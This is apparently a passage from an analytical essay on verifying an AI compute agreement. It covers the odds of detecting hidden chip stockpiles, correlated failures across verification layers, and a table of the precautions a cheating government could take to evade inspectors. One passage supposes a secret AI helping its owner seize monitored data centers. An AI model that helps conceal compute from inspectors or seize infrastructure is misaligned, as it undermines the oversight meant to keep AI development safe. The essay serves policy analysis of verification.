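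An agreement that treats any training run above 10^26 FLOP as dangerous has failed if 500,000 chips are missing, but an agreement meant to stop one country from overtaking the other might still work if the monitored chips stay far enough ahead of the missing ones in total computing power.

### How much several methods add

No single search method is likely to find nearly all the hidden chips, but several imperfect methods can do much better together. As an invented example, inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site. They use three methods that would find such a site with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, and none finds anything. For simplicity, it assumes that the methods never raise false alarms.

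If the methods are independent, the chance that all three would miss a real site is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

chance that a site exists = (0.2 × 0.21) ÷ (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

The search has reduced the chance of a hidden site from 20% to 5%. But suppose the methods fail together, so that the weaker two never find a site that the best one has missed. Then only the 50% counts:

chance that a site exists = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

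The remaining risk is more than twice as high, although each method is exactly as good as before.

Real methods would usually fall in between. Suppose that 30% of the sites a cheater might build are so well hidden that all of the inspectors' methods miss them, and that the methods work independently on the rest. If each method keeps the same overall success rate, the remaining chance that a hidden site exists is about 8%. No number of extra methods with the same blind spot can bring it below 7%. Inspectors would gain more from adding one mediocre method that works on the well-hidden sites than from adding ten good methods that share the blind spot.

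The result also depends on how suspicious a government was to begin with. One that started with a 50% chance of a hidden site would still estimate a 17% chance after three independent searches found nothing. Two governments with different initial suspicions could therefore accept the same evidence and calculation and still disagree about whether to keep the agreement.

### Are the six layers independent?

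Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and describe them as largely independent. The first is security features built into AI chips, and the second and third are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work.

It is reasonable to expect the layers of verification to fail independently for chips that inspectors know about. A flaw in a chip's built-in security would not disable a separate sensor on its power cable, and an engineer could still report a secret training run if both failed. But much of the technology is still unbuilt or untested, so nobody has measured how often the layers would fail together.

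At a hidden site, however, the three hardware layers are certain to fail together, because inspectors don't know of any chip there to attach a device to or query remotely. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying AI workloads, has the same limit. One reader objects that it needs trusted chip tracking, since a government and its companies could together build a data center without inspectors knowing. The author agrees that this problem is very important, but considers it out of scope and its solutions more political than technical.

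Only three of the six layers apply to a hidden site, those that rely on people, and a small, vetted staff would undermine all three. Intelligence gathering depends less on what staff reveal than the other two do, because intelligence services can also intercept messages or examine satellite images.

The chip ledger and remote detection would add evidence from outside the six layers. Each precaution a cheater takes could weaken several methods, as the table shows.

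| Precaution | Methods it weakens together |
|---|---|
| Dividing the chips among small sites | Satellite images, infrared images, records of large power connections |
| Buying from domestic factories that the government controls | Chip ledger, customs data, bank reports |
| Keeping the cluster offline | Location verification, network records |
| Employing a small, vetted staff | Whistleblower programs, interviews, human intelligence sources |

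These precautions can interfere with one another. For example, dividing the chips among small sites helps hide them from satellites but requires a larger staff. Chinese chips don't appear in NVIDIA's sales records, but a run needs more of them and probably more electricity. Detection methods from different rows may therefore work better together than the assumption of independence implies. Inspectors should spread their effort across the rows, for instance by recording serial numbers at packaging plants and protecting whistleblowers, before they pay for a second kind of satellite image.

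### Reasons a small hidden stock might not matter

A hidden program would be isolated, so it could not easily replace broken chips, earn money from customers or rent extra capacity for a large experiment. One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that chips probably break after about five years, which would seriously hurt a covert program that could not get new ones. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, 500,000 would shrink to about 54,000 in ten years.

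The program would also need researchers who could disappear from public work without anyone noticing. A few dozen people might be enough to train a model from published methods, but they would have trouble keeping up with thousands of researchers elsewhere.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Plan A therefore tries to finish its safety work within about ten years of the deal. The project also expects detection to improve. In its scenario, both governments are confident by 2040 that no covert program exists, partly because of better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI without exposing private data, neither of which inspectors can count on yet.

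The monitored chips might also protect against the hidden ones. One of Plan A's authors argues that a covert program with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage if everyone else had powerful monitored AI. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, the same program might be only a few years from automating AI research, and no one else would have comparable AI to counter it.

The critic replies that a world without advanced chips would be safer. To turn a smarter AI into military power there, the cheater would have to build robots, factories and more chips, and other countries would notice. In Plan A's world, the monitored data centers and robots already exist, and a secret AI could help its owner seize some of them. *Additional research for Plan A* summarizes a related objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra monitored computing "dry tinder" because companies could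 quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement broke down.

If the agreement breaks down, Plan A calls for mutual destruction of the monitored chips. This would prevent either side from using them to race ahead, but it would make any hidden chips far more valuable. If the governments destroyed 98.5% of the world's chips, whoever had hidden the other 1.5% would own nearly all that remained. A hidden stock that mattered little while the agreement held could then determine who was ahead.

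### Reasons it might matter more each year

Another reader asked why the covert program in Plan A would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and companies would have reached superintelligence in 2031 if they had kept racing. The covert program would therefore seem to take more than ten years to do roughly one year's work.

The author's answer is that it has far fewer chips. A rough calculation shows how much else has to go right. With 1/200 of the monitored research computing, the covert program can match a year of that work in one year only once better algorithms have cut the computation needed by a factor of 200:

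years of waiting = log(200) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

This takes less than five years if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and 13 years if it falls 1.5-fold a year. For it to take ten years, the rate would have to be about 1.7-fold a year, so the agreement would have to slow algorithmic progress to roughly half its estimated pace. This calculation is much simpler than the project's own model, but it suggests that a ten-year wait depends as much on controlling research as on finding chips.

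Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms while letting the monitored stock of chips grow, because a hidden program can copy an idea but not a data center. It would also require companies to publish their algorithms, on the theory that they will invest less in discoveries they can't keep to themselves. But a covert program could read the publications too. According to a commenter, one of Plan A's authors has since said on a podcast that regulation, and not just transparency, would have to account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

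The critic who favors dismantling the chip industry doubts that regulators could slow progress more than twofold. He expects them to be understaffed and distracted, and to notice an important improvement only after several companies have copied it. If he is right about the limit, Plan A would need almost all the slowing he considers possible.

Better algorithms can also outweigh the loss of worn-out chips. If a fifth of a hidden stock fails each year while algorithms improve threefold, the remaining chips can do 2.4 times as much useful work as the full stock did the year before. The stock would weaken only if algorithms improved less than 1.25-fold a year. Negotiators therefore can't rely on wear to solve the problem unless they also nearly stop algorithmic progress.

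Progress in running models would also help a covert program. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that computing hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, while using an AI model gets about 40 times cheaper. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 28 for more efficient models, better software and lower profit margins. More efficient models and better software would let a covert program do more with the chips it already has. These prices are for running models, so they don't show that training gets cheaper at the same rate.

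That distinction matters less if AI systems do the research. A covert program could then use its chips to run many copies of an AI researcher, which would ease its shortage of human staff. It would also weaken the three layers of verification that rely on people, since an AI researcher can't meet privately with an inspector. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors says that covert programs would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had automated coding at AI companies. He thinks starting one year before that point looks very good, and starting earlier would be even better. The agreement's start date may therefore matter as much as the percentage of chips that inspectors find.

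Readers also disagree about how much a single discovery could change. One fears that researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controls on large clusters would then no longer help. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, so small or isolated groups are unlikely to make such a discovery. Neither offers a measurement that would settle the question. A third reader uses a common but very uncertain estimate that matching a human brain takes about a petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second. An H100 runs at roughly that speed, so if anyone knew how to do it, 1.5 million of them could in principle run more than a million such minds.

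For now, inspectors can concentrate on AI chips and ignore ordinary computers. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. But Plan A would consider limits on consumer hardware if its production were on course to double, which Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. If algorithms improved enough to train a dangerous model on a university's cluster, inspectors would have to search for chips that the original agreement did not require anyone to declare.
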